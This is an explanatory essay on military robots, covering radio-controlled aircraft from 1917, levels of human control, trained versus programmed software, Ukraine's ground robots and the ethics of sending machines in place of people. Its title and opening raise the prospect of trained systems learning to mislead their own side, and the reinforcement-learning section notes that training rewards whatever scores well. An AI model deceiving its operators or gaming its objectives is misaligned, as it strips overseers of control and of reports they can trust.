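# Military robots in place of soldiers and pilots, and the risk that autonomous systems learn to deceive

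## Military robots: kinds, control and learning

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle, aircraft or vessel that armed forces use, whether a person steers it remotely or it does some of its work alone. Armed forces buy these machines largely to keep people out of danger, since a robot can approach a bomb or enter defended airspace with nobody on board. For most of their history, military robots did very little without a person at the controls. They now do more on their own, and more of their software comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The people who deploy the machines have to judge from tests and reports what the machines will do. They now also have to consider whether a trained system could learn to mislead its own side, which was hardly a concern with older equipment.

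The PackBot is a typical land robot. It runs on tracks, fits in a backpack, and has a camera and an arm that let an operator inspect and disarm a roadside bomb from a safe distance. The best-known flying example is the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the US military first used for reconnaissance and later armed with missiles. Remus is a small underwater vehicle that hunts for mines. *The Pentagon's Robots* (Carafano and Gudgel, 2007) reports that Remus vehicles searched nearly a square mile of the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 16 hours in 2003, a job that would have taken divers 21 days.

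*Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) defines a robot more narrowly, as an uninhabited system with at least some autonomy, which generally includes the ability to sense its surroundings and react to them. Many of the machines that soldiers call robots barely meet this definition, because a person directs their every move.

### From radio control to Iraq

Radio control of a full-sized aircraft dates from March 1917, when a British monoplane called the Aerial Target took off and responded to commands from the ground. Theatrum Belli's *L'Aerial Target aux origines du drone militaire armé* recounts that the operator then pushed a manoeuvre too far. The aircraft looped, its engine stalled, and it came down so close to the watching officials that they scattered. Londonist's *Military Drones Were Made In London... 100 Years Ago* reports that engineers had adapted the same control system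 to fast Royal Navy boats by 1918.

The American Kettering Bug, from the same years, had no radio link. Its crew set the controls before launch, and after a fixed time a circuit shut off the engine, the wings came off, and the aircraft fell to earth with 180 pounds of explosive. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Kettering Aerial Torpedo "Bug"* reports that fewer than 50 were built before the Armistice and that none saw combat. Engineers still face the choice between these two designs. A radio link lets a person correct or recall the machine in flight, which is impossible with preset controls, but an enemy can break the link.

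In the Second World War, the Allies quickly tried to jam the radio link to Germany's guided bombs. Germany fielded the radio-controlled Fritz X in 1943. An operator in the bomber corrected the bomb's course as it fell and had to keep both it and the target in sight, helped by flares in the bomb's fins. On 9 September two of these bombs hit the Italian battleship Roma, which sank with 1,393 sailors. *Fritz X* (Cox, 2018) records that the Allies had radio jammers in place by the end of that month, although the jammers at first transmitted on the wrong frequency. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German "Fritz X" Guided Bomb* notes that later versions trailed a wire so that they could not be jammed. The American effort, Operation Aphrodite, went worse. Crews took off in old bombers full of explosives, armed them, handed over radio control to a second aircraft and parachuted out. Darack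 writes in *A Brief History of Unmanned Aircraft* that none of the bombers reached its target and several crewmen died.

Progress after 1945 was patchy. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, describes a US reconnaissance drone, the Fire Fly, that flew 3,435 missions in Southeast Asia while 16 per cent of the aircraft crashed, and an Army drone programme that spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes before it was cancelled. He attributes the change in the 1990s to satellite navigation, which from 1995 gave both an uncrewed aircraft and its operator the aircraft's position at any moment. The Predator first flew in 1994. Ground robots came into wide use with the roadside bombs in Iraq. The invasion force of 2003 had none, but Singer counts 150 in Iraq by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008.

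Almost all of these robots were remotely controlled, including SWORDS, a tracked robot with a gun mount in place of a gripping arm. An operator drove it and fired its gun by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. The ground robots that Ukraine has since sent to the front and the uncrewed combat aircraft now in development descend from these machines.

### Three arrangements of control

Discussions of autonomy usually distinguish three relationships between a machine and a person, and a single supply robot can move through all three. In 2007 the US Army was developing the MULE, a six-wheeled carrier designed to haul 1,900 pounds of equipment over rough ground. A vehicle like it might have to bring ammunition to a unit a few kilometres ahead.

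In the simplest case, an operator watches the robot's camera feed and steers it the whole way. A slightly more capable robot might drive itself to a river crossing, then wait for the operator to tell it to go on. Both have a human *in the loop*, since the robot needs a person's input to complete the job.

In supervised autonomy, also called having a human *on the loop*, the robot chooses its own path and keeps going while an operator follows it on a screen and can halt it if it heads for a ditch. If the operator does nothing, the robot carries on, whereas a robot with a human in the loop stops and waits. Safety under supervised autonomy therefore depends on someone noticing the ditch in time.

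Then the robot drives into a valley where the enemy is jamming the radio. It keeps following its route, and nobody can stop it. The human is now *out of the loop*, and the robot is usually called fully autonomous, even though its software may be unchanged and only the person's ability to intervene has been lost. Engineers decide in advance what the robot does when it loses contact, and they could instead have it halt or turn round. The PackBot, which was mostly remotely controlled, could already retrace its path to where it had started.

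*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move back and forth between these arrangements. Even when humans are "out of the loop", someone still loaded the vehicle, picked the destination and decided that the trip was worth the risk.

### Autonomy belongs to a task

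The supply robot drives itself but does not choose where the ammunition goes, and the word "autonomous" does not make that distinction. Scharre advises treating the word as meaningless until someone names the task. He compares a landmine with a toaster. Both are simple mechanisms that work with the human out of the loop once somebody has set them, but they pose different problems.

If the supply robot carried a machine gun, it might navigate entirely by itself while a soldier watched through its camera and fired every shot. The human would be on the loop or out of it for driving, but in the loop for shooting. Crewed warships have had the reverse combination for decades. Sailors steer the ship, while its Phalanx gun can, under conditions they have set, pick out and fire on an incoming missile without anyone triggering each shot. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, says in ChinaTalk's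 *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon by its autonomy in one task, selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by an operator.

Even the use of force can be divided into smaller tasks. Scharre told a United Nations meeting in 2015 that machines already helped to identify possible targets, track them, time the shot and home in on them (CNAS, 2015). Autonomy is most common in movement. SIPRI's dataset of 381 military systems with some autonomous function includes 336 that could move, of which 277 could direct some of their own motion. The dataset is a sample from the largest arms-producing countries, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Autonomous movement is easier to build for air and water, which have few obstacles and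 well-understood physics, than for land, which has rubble, ditches and people who behave unpredictably.

A machine's intelligence is a poor guide to how much control a person has over it. A landmine has no intelligence and nobody supervises it, while a drone with an excellent image-recognition system may still need a person to approve each shot.

### Programmed and trained software

In programmed software, a person has written the rules. The simplest example is again the landmine, which detonates if the weight on it is between two limits. Large air-defence systems such as the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot follow much longer chains of such rules. When they fail, engineers can in principle trace which rule produced which action. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report addressed to the US Congress, contrasts these systems with newer ones in this respect.

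Programmed software can still plan. SIPRI's example is the Meteor, a long-range air-to-air missile. To compute a fast, fuel-efficient approach to its target, it combines sensor readings with a model of how the world works and a formula that scores possible courses of action. Engineers wrote the model, the formula and the search method, so they know what the missile is calculating and why, although they did not specify its exact path in advance.

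Trained software is usually based on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To build one that recognises tanks, developers collect many pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "no tank". They feed in a picture, compare the network's answer with the label, and adjust the values slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network classifies new pictures fairly well, provided that they resemble the ones in the collection. No one writes down what a tank looks like. The rule the network uses is spread across its values, and even its developers may be unable to read it.

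Networks therefore make strange mistakes. SIPRI cites an experiment in which a change to a photograph of a lion, too small for a human eye to notice, led a network to label the picture a library. Developers can freeze a network before deployment so that every copy keeps the parameter values they tested. A network that continues training in the field may learn things that nobody intended.

Labelled examples work when people already know the right answers. Nobody can list the correct movement of the controls at every instant of a dogfight, so for tasks like this developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which they write a scoring rule instead of supplying answers. A simulated fighter might gain points for getting behind its opponent and lose them for hitting the ground. The software tries actions, at first almost at random, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher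 scores more likely next time. Over millions of attempts, the software can learn manoeuvres that no one showed it, because the developers specified only the scoring rule and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

A *language model* is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of a text. To do this well across an enormous body of writing, it has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts, computer code and how people argue. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and finish tasks. The trained model can draft a report, break a goal into steps or write a program. If someone connects it to other software, such as a database or a mapping tool, the text it produces can also operate that software.

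### What today's machines contain

In 2017 SIPRI found that machine learning in weapons was still experimental and thought deployment unlikely in the near future, a forecast that was soon outdated. The US Defense Department had set up Project Maven in April of that year to speed its adoption of machine learning. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) treats that date as the turning point in American priorities. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes machine learning as already present in a growing number of deployed weapon systems, including uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. Older autonomous weapons typically run on fixed rules.

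The best-documented use of trained software on board is recognising things in images. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in "last mile" autonomy, a modern response to the jamming that began in 1943. A person flies the drone most of the way, and if the radio link fails near the target, the onboard software completes the attack. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module for this purpose. A South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, can lock on to fixed targets using a network that its makers trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a weapon, and point out that this many frames would fill less than ten hours of film. Their doubt is reasonable, although the comparison is a little unfair because well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than neighbouring film frames do.

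Some experimental military systems use reinforcement learning. The German firm Helsing had its Centaur software control a Saab Gripen E fighter in a mock air battle against a piloted Gripen, with a human aboard the software-controlled jet to supervise. Helsing says the software can gain decades' worth of simulated combat experience in 24 hours.

Militaries mostly use language models in the offices where people decide what the robots and aircraft will do. Firms advertise the models for summarising intelligence and drafting briefings. ARI cites press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside the Maven system during operations against Iran in 2026. Maven sorts through sensor data and proposes targets, and people decide what to do about those targets.

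Much of this remains secret, and Wood and colleagues admit to some educated guesses about the systems they survey. Judging by the public evidence, a military robot in service today most likely uses programmed software to steer and to limit what it may do, and a trained network that labels what the camera shows but does not plan. Trained systems that do plan, or that write reports for commanders, are so far mainly in test aircraft and at headquarters.

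## Which dangerous tasks machines have taken over

Most of the machines described so far do little on their own, yet armies routinely say that they replace soldiers. The word "replace" covers three changes. A machine can take over a task, supplying the skill that a person used to provide. The person can move to a safer place and keep doing the same job through a camera and a radio link. Or the armed forces may no longer need anyone in the role.

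A Predator pilot flies the aircraft much as she would from a cockpit, but from a ground station that may be on another continent. An ordinary autopilot takes over the task of flying while the pilot stays in the aircraft, exposed to whatever hits it. In other cases the crew role has disappeared. The US Air Force's C-17 transport flies without the navigator and flight engineer that earlier transports carried, and satellite navigation and computers do their jobs, rather than people on the ground.

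An army's claim to have spared its people can refer to different changes. Automating a task doesn't protect anyone who still has to sit beside the machine. Moving people away from the danger protects them, but the army must still recruit, train and pay them. A shortage of people eases mainly when roles disappear, or when one person at a screen can do the work of several in the field.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

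The usual rule of thumb is to give machines jobs that are "dull, dirty and dangerous". The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap* of 2005 gave examples of each from aviation. Dull work included the 30-hour round trips that B-2 bomber crews flew from Missouri to Serbia in 1999. The dirty work was collecting samples from the clouds of nuclear tests, which the US military did with pilotless aircraft between 1946 and 1948. The dangerous work was reconnaissance over defended territory.

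Robots have long been used in bomb disposal. The British Army began using a small tracked robot called Wheelbarrow in Northern Ireland in 1972, and the procedure has changed little since. A technician, perhaps a hundred metres away, drives the robot up to the suspicious object and examines it through the camera. He may then use the robot to fire a jet of water that breaks the bomb's circuit before it can detonate. The robot does the approach and the handling, which are the parts most likely to kill somebody, but the technician still decides what the object is and how to deal with it. He also has to approach the object himself, in an armoured suit, when the robot cannot reach it, for example because it cannot climb the stairs.

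So the bomb technician has moved, but the army still needs the same expertise. A newer example is NEO-1, a mine-clearing robot that *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026) lists among the machines Ukraine approved this year. It is meant to clear ground "with minimal risk to the operator", so it still has an operator.

The slogan "dull, dirty and dangerous" explains why armed forces want to give a job to robots, but it is a poor guide to whether robots can do it. Robots suit bomb disposal, though it was never dull, because the dangerous part is short and the technician can see most of what he needs through a camera. Clearing an enemy trench is at least as dangerous, but robots are still bad at it.

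### A target set by law

In Section 220 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of operational deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, would be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress specified remotely controlled technology, so the drafters mostly had in mind crews who would keep operating their vehicles from a distance.

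The armed forces missed both targets. By 2010 they were flying many Predators and larger Reapers, but these slow propeller aircraft hardly counted as deep-strike aircraft because a modern air-defence network could easily shoot them down. The Pentagon had ended its joint programme for uncrewed strike jets in 2006. One descendant of that programme, the Navy's X-47B, first flew in 2011 and landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but never entered service. On land, the Army was relying on Future Combat Systems, a very large modernisation programme that included the MULE carrier, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. In 2015 the Army had thousands of small robots, mostly for dealing with bombs, but no fleet of uncrewed combat vehicles.

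Robots had spread quickly in those years, but in jobs the law did not mention. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted aircraft that could watch a road all day and robots that could inspect objects beside it. Neither job required a machine to survive against a well-equipped enemy.

### Supplying the front in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots do face such an enemy, and they are now the largest test on land of using machines in place of soldiers. The army turned to them because of first-person-view (FPV) drones and a shortage of troops. FPV drones are small attack drones that pilots steer using an onboard camera. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes a "kill zone" near the front where these drones have effectively shut out ordinary vehicles. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline units often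 have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

Supplies used to pass from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles, and finally to soldiers who carried them on foot. Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that robots came in at the end of this chain, between the last point a conventional vehicle can reach at tolerable risk and the positions beyond it. A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms on top of his own kit, one robot carries the load of eight to twelve soldiers.

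Ukraine's use of ground robots for logistics and evacuation has grown very fast. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* gives a little over 2,900 missions for November 2025. The ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) counts 7,511 in January 2026, 11,028 in April, 16,664 in June and 25,143 in August. The latest monthly total, for October 2026, is 31,398, more than four times January's.

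The ministry takes all these totals from the military's own software, and its labels have changed slightly. It first described the March missions as "combat and logistical" and later listed the same month under logistics and evacuation. This probably makes little difference, since fighting is a small part of the work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Bidochko also reports that the brigade's robots delivered 300 tons a month by early 2026, up from 30 tons a month a year earlier.

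On nearly all of these runs, someone in a shelter steers the robot by its cameras, usually over the Starlink satellite network. This spares soldiers from carrying the load themselves. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the robots as labour-intensive to deploy, and units need people to load, repair and steer them.

In at least one reported case, a ground robot drove itself. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) relays a National Guard regiment's claim that its robot covered nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to find its way and detect obstacles. The regiment says this lets operators watch for mines and drones instead of steering, and lets the robot keep going if it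 loses its link. The report includes no independent confirmation of the claim, and a route scanned in advance is much easier to drive than unfamiliar ground.

### Evacuating the wounded

Ground robots have taken on some evacuations of trapped and wounded soldiers. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre journey and brought him back alive. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a robot called Bizon to evacuate a casualty because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. It needed 12 hours to cover about 12 kilometres each way. An FPV drone hit it and it briefly lost its link, but the casualty survived. Bidochko argues that losing six robots in the earlier rescue was justifiable because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly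 over the same ground.

The price of the machines supports her argument. *Меньше погибших в килзоне* (Yanenko, 2026) gives prices of about $5,000 to $6,000 for a basic Ukrainian robot and up to $20,000 for a fully equipped one. Even at the higher price, the six lost robots would have cost $120,000 in total.

Robots carry out only 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations at the front, according to Colonel Ihor Plis, who coordinates military medicine in Ukraine's Medical Forces. Most of the wounded still leave on foot, on somebody's shoulders or in a vehicle. Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* (2026), which reports his figure, also describes a unit that lost five robots in a row during one mission. A casualty may wait days for a robot because units often combine evacuation with supply runs and collect the wounded on the return trip.

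This is hard to reconcile with the 3rd Assault Brigade's report that robots now carry all of its wounded and dead from the battlefield. The brigade is presumably exceptional, which would explain part of the difference. The two accounts may also cover different parts of the journey. Radio Svoboda's *Дрони рятують життя солдатів* describes a crew that twice failed to reach two wounded men and lost three wheels to mines on the second attempt. A robot then brought the men about three kilometres to a place the crew could reach. A statistician could count that as an evacuation by robot, by vehicle or by both. The National Guard's figure of 499 people evacuated by drones and ground robots, in Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026), is also hard to interpret because it includes the dead.

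An operator can now drive a wounded soldier out by robot, but nobody can treat the soldier during the ride. A soldier with a tourniquet high on the thigh may lose the whole leg after hours on a robot, according to Artem Yatsenko of the volunteer medical battalion Hospitallers. Medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move the tourniquet on the way. The Medical Forces therefore still prefer armoured ambulances with medics aboard wherever the risk is acceptable, as their deputy commander explains in Glavcom's *Евакуація поранених* (2026).

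Sometimes a robot's failure puts another person in danger. At dawn one day in August 2026, two wounded soldiers were stuck in the middle of a road, strapped to a ground robot that Russian drone pilots were hunting. Vladyslav Polskyi, a company commander, decided that a second robot would take too long, so he drove out without body armour, in a pickup with no jamming equipment, and brought them back. Robots have brought soldiers out alive, but LB.ua's *Вивезти пораненого з кілзони* (2026) also quotes Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman who calls today's robots a means of evacuating the dead and an act of desperation. His description is too sweeping, but it helps explain why the Medical Forces judge a robot evacuation mainly by whether the casualty reached the next stage, and give less weight to speed.

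### Holding ground and attacking

In August 2024 Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea, raided the Russian-held Kinburn Spit and withdrew. In July 2026 Ukraine raided the same spit without sending anyone ashore. An uncrewed boat carried a ground robot armed with a remotely operated machine gun, and the robot drove onto the beach and engaged targets. Few cases allow such a direct comparison, although the raid by one robot was much smaller than the 2024 landing, which involved men from five units.

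Robots have also taken the place of a garrison. Ukrainian officers say that in late 2025 a single remotely controlled robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier present. A gunner watched and fired from elsewhere. Kirichenko (2026) notes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the robot was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all, which also required people.

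Attacks without infantry tend to combine several machines. North of Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, reports that no troops were needed nearby. In January, according to the Lowy Institute, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman. In both cases, soldiers still did the work, operating the machines from a distance.

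The Third Army Corps has the boldest plan. It wants to replace around a third of its frontline troops with machines by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* still described this as an aim in September. Accounts of the plan differ. Dagens' *Ukraine reveals new plan to revolutionize the frontline* (2026) first describes machines taking over about 30 per cent of the infantry's tasks, then quotes the corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, as saying that up to 30 per cent of infantrymen could leave the line of contact this year, and perhaps 80 per cent later. Robots could take over a third of the tasks without allowing a third of the soldiers to leave, since each soldier might just do less carrying.

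Soldiers who left the front line would not necessarily leave the army. Most members of the corps's robot unit NC13 are former infantrymen, and Reuters saw them in a command centre using handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. An operator's job further back has replaced their old role on one part of the front. This could still be a large gain for an army at half strength if one operator covers ground that used to take several soldiers, but the corps's headline figure does not include the ratio of operators to soldiers replaced.

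### What holds the ground robots back

The most basic limit is terrain. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. Kirichenko adds that when small groups of Russian soldiers infiltrate a town, Ukraine needs soldiers to clear it and hold it. This work involves stairs, doors, rubble and quick judgements about who is hiding in the next room. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, accepts that robots already reduce casualties but does not think the technology is good enough to replace people at scale.

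The robots are also slow and easy to hit, so units often run them at night. Loss rates vary widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone. That is about 3 per cent of missions, whereas six of the seven robots used in the rescue of the trapped soldier were lost. The commander's figures cover only one unit, before the expansion of 2026, and evacuations often had help from artillery, aerial drones and diversions, which presumably reduced losses.

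Ukrainian units lose some ground robots for reasons other than enemy action. *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that operators have complained of loose antennas, a safety cut-off that tripped while the robot was driving, and radio controls that failed when a friendly drone flew past. It also describes a considerable supply problem. Soldiers estimate that nearly 200 models are in circulation, of which about 33 are available through the official marketplace. An officer in the Azov Corps says that units have to modify "basically every one" before use, and spare batteries can be harder to obtain than a new robot. One battalion commander saw operators use the same supply route for half a year, which gave Russian drone pilots plenty of time to learn it.

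Production figures need the same care as mission counts, because a robot under contract may not be in use yet. Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots by the middle of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. By mid-May, units had ordered over 3,000 through the marketplace and received just over 1,000 of them, not counting direct purchases. Training also lagged, as the number of units with ground robots had roughly doubled in six months and experienced instructors were scarce.

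### From the cockpit to the ground station

Air forces have had remotely piloted aircraft for much longer, and the results are clearer. The Reaper still needs a pilot and a sensor operator, but they control it remotely, like the Predator's pilot. The US Air Force has lost at least 45 Reapers in the Middle East, none with a pilot aboard, including some in the operations against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* reports that these losses cut the fleet to 135. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in May that Reapers had carried out far more strikes in the Iran campaign than any other aircraft.

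Remote control probably saved fewer than 45 aircrews, because commanders would probably not have sent crewed aircraft that slow into the same airspace, or would have sent them less often. Commanders used the freedom to accept losses that the Reaper, among other things, gave them.

A newer type of aircraft flies alongside crewed fighters. The US version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet with no cockpit that flies itself while a person gives it tasks. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In September it announced that it wanted at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes this as an increase over its recent plans. The first contracts cover only 150. The new target is better supported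 than the one in the act of 2001, since one factory has already finished its first production aircraft, but Wilsbach said in September that the Air Force had not yet decided what the next version should do.

In July 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. According to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an investor-oriented account that relies on trade magazines, the aircraft's software received data on the target and a human operator then authorised the shot. The target was digital, so the test exercised missile release and data flow but did not show that the aircraft could bring down a real opponent. Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat had each already destroyed a flying target drone with an air-to-air missile in late 2025. China showed several uncrewed combat jets at its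 military parade in September 2025, but it is hard to tell from outside how close they are to regular service.

These aircraft fly themselves, while a person supervises them and decides whether to fire. A fighter pilot may be safer if an uncrewed jet flies ahead of her, but she is still in the air and now has several aircraft to think about. Her role would disappear only if air forces bought uncrewed jets instead of crewed ones and cut the number of pilots. The American announcements do not commit the Air Force to either step.

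In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, which Heron Systems trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to nil. The contest favoured the software because the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position. The program also won with head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid human pilots to make in training.

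In December 2022, similar software began flying a real aircraft, the X-62A, which is an F-16 modified for software control. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, never had to take over. In these flights, as in the Gripen trials with Helsing's Centaur software, a machine did the most demanding part of a fighter pilot's work, but people stayed in the cockpit. Decades earlier, the Reaper had moved its crew out of the aircraft while still relying on them to fly it. This suggests that how advanced a machine is has little bearing on how much safety it brings.

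### Missions and lives

Ukraine's mission counts measure activity. Estimating how many lives the robots saved also requires knowing what share of the missions people would otherwise have made, and how often such a trip kills someone. Invented rates show how widely the estimates can vary. If soldiers would have made half of August's 25,143 missions, and one trip in a hundred would have killed a soldier, the robots saved about 126 people that month. If soldiers would have made only a tenth of the missions, and one trip in a thousand would have been fatal, the robots saved two or three. The published totals are consistent with both estimates.

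Some missions may not have spared a soldier a trip. Heavy aerial drones already supply some positions almost entirely, so a robot may have replaced another machine. In a brigade at half strength, there may have been nobody to send, and the position would have gone without supplies. A robot that brings water to such a position may well save the defenders' lives, but it does not spare a soldier the trip.

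Each successful mission earns a unit points that it can exchange for equipment, according to Kyiv Independent, so units have a good reason to record everything and perhaps to split one job into two. Failed missions earn nothing, and the army's monthly totals don't show how many robots were lost on the way. The ministry does publish a count of the Russian robots that its drones have hit, and Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) puts the total at 4,073 in 2026 up to 23 November. The ministry argues that these losses push Russia back towards using armoured vehicles and soldiers to supply its troops. If the ministry is right, Ukraine's own robots protect people only for as long as Ukraine can replace them.

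Official claims about casualties are even less well supported. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, but Euromaidan Press reports the figure with no period, baseline or method. The Defence Ministry says only that each mission "can potentially" help to protect lives. Reuters suggests that commanders with robots could also attempt operations that would once have caused too many casualties, and some of those operations will still put people at risk.

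The robots have very likely saved lives, because the roads they use are deadly and many of the robots that burned there had no one aboard. The 3rd Assault Brigade has already reported its robot deliveries in tons. If it also reported the casualties on its supply runs, by robot and on foot, before and after the robots arrived, outsiders could compare deaths per ton and begin to estimate how many lives the robots have saved.

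## The moral argument for sending machines instead of people

Even a good estimate of the lives saved would not settle whether a commander has a duty to send a robot when one is available. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in "Moral Predators" (2010) that commanders do have this duty. He was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, but his argument carries over to robots on the ground:

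1. It is wrong to order someone to run a potentially lethal risk that serves no purpose, meaning that a safer method would achieve the same good goal.
2. For some military tasks, a machine can achieve the goal as well as a person on the spot, and as justly.
3. A person who went on such a task would therefore run a risk that serves no purpose.
4. So the commander ought to send the machine.

Strawser calls the opening idea the principle of unnecessary risk. The principle applies only when the goal is good, and *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes his case for drones as convincing, provided the war is just. In an unjust war, the commander should not order the mission at all, whether with soldiers or robots.

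The argument assumes very little, and it is compatible with the view that soldiers may have to accept terrible risks when those risks achieve something. Anyone who wants to keep sending people has to show either that the risk to them achieves something or that the machine does the job worse. Strawser also thinks the aim is old. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him on "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", and the same principle would justify spears, guns and tanks.

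### What "as well and as justly" demands

Suppose a wounded soldier is three kilometres from an aid station, and the commander can send either an ambulance with a crew of two or a robot. Strawser's argument favours the robot if both would bring him back in the same condition, but he would get no treatment on the way if the robot carried him.

Suppose that on a fairly quiet road each of the two crew members has a 1 per cent chance of dying, and the casualty's chance of survival is 90 per cent by ambulance and 80 per cent by robot. Sending the crew adds 0.02 expected deaths among them but prevents 0.1 by getting the casualty treated on the way. The risk serves a purpose, so the principle does not forbid sending them. On a road where drones destroy most ambulances, the casualty would probably die along with the crew. The robot then does the job at least as well, and the commander should send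 it.

The difficult cases are in between. If each of the two crew members has a 10 per cent chance of dying and the ambulance raises the casualty's chance of survival by only five percentage points, sending the robot means fewer expected deaths. But the crew's risk would still help the casualty, so it is not unnecessary in Strawser's sense. The commander has to weigh the danger to two people against one person's treatment, and the principle of unnecessary risk provides no method for doing so.

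On an armed patrol, acting justly is the harder condition to meet. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by a US Army officer at the Naval War College, lists the rules the Army teaches its soldiers. They must fight only enemy combatants, disarm those who surrender, care for the wounded of both sides and destroy no more than the mission requires. The operator of a robot with a machine gun can obey the first rule if the camera shows enough to identify combatants. But the robot cannot bandage anyone, and it cannot easily disarm a prisoner, even though Russian soldiers have surrendered to a robot. Unless soldiers follow it, some of the patrol's duties will go undone.

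Shay also considers a robot that searches a building before soldiers enter. If someone shoots at it, the soldiers learn that the building is dangerous and lose at most a machine. A gun on the robot would let the operator shoot back, but at a person who may be hard to identify and who is not threatening anyone's life at that moment. Using the robot to search easily meets Strawser's condition, but arming it needs a separate justification. The US Army sent three armed SWORDS robots to Iraq in June 2007, then stopped the test before any of them had fired a shot and never publicly explained why.

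### Moving the risk to someone else

A commander who keeps soldiers at a distance may expose civilians instead. A soldier who walks up to a house can hear children inside, so sending an armed drone in the soldier's place lowers the soldier's risk but may raise the family's. According to Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that soldiers should accept even a greater risk themselves before they impose a given risk on civilians. He calls a doctrine that departs from this view the "priority of combatants." In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Sparrow (2010) finds it admirable that planners care about their own soldiers, but suspects that this care has come partly to the detriment of the people who live where the wars take place.

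Strawser replies that if the machine puts civilians in more danger than a soldier would, it does not do the task as justly, and there is no longer a duty to send it. Distance can also help civilians, since an operator whose life is safe can watch for longer before firing. The reply is sound, but it makes the argument depend on a comparison that is hard to make. McMahan notes that nobody knows the relevant probabilities even approximately, and Kneram (2012), in *Enabling Soldiers with Robots*, found reports of civilian casualties from American drone strikes in Pakistan difficult or impossible to verify.

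The risk can also move to the operators. Kneram, a US Army colonel, points out that drone operators are combatants and therefore lawful targets, as are their bases. Many of those bases are in the United States, so using drones to protect soldiers abroad could draw attacks on American towns.

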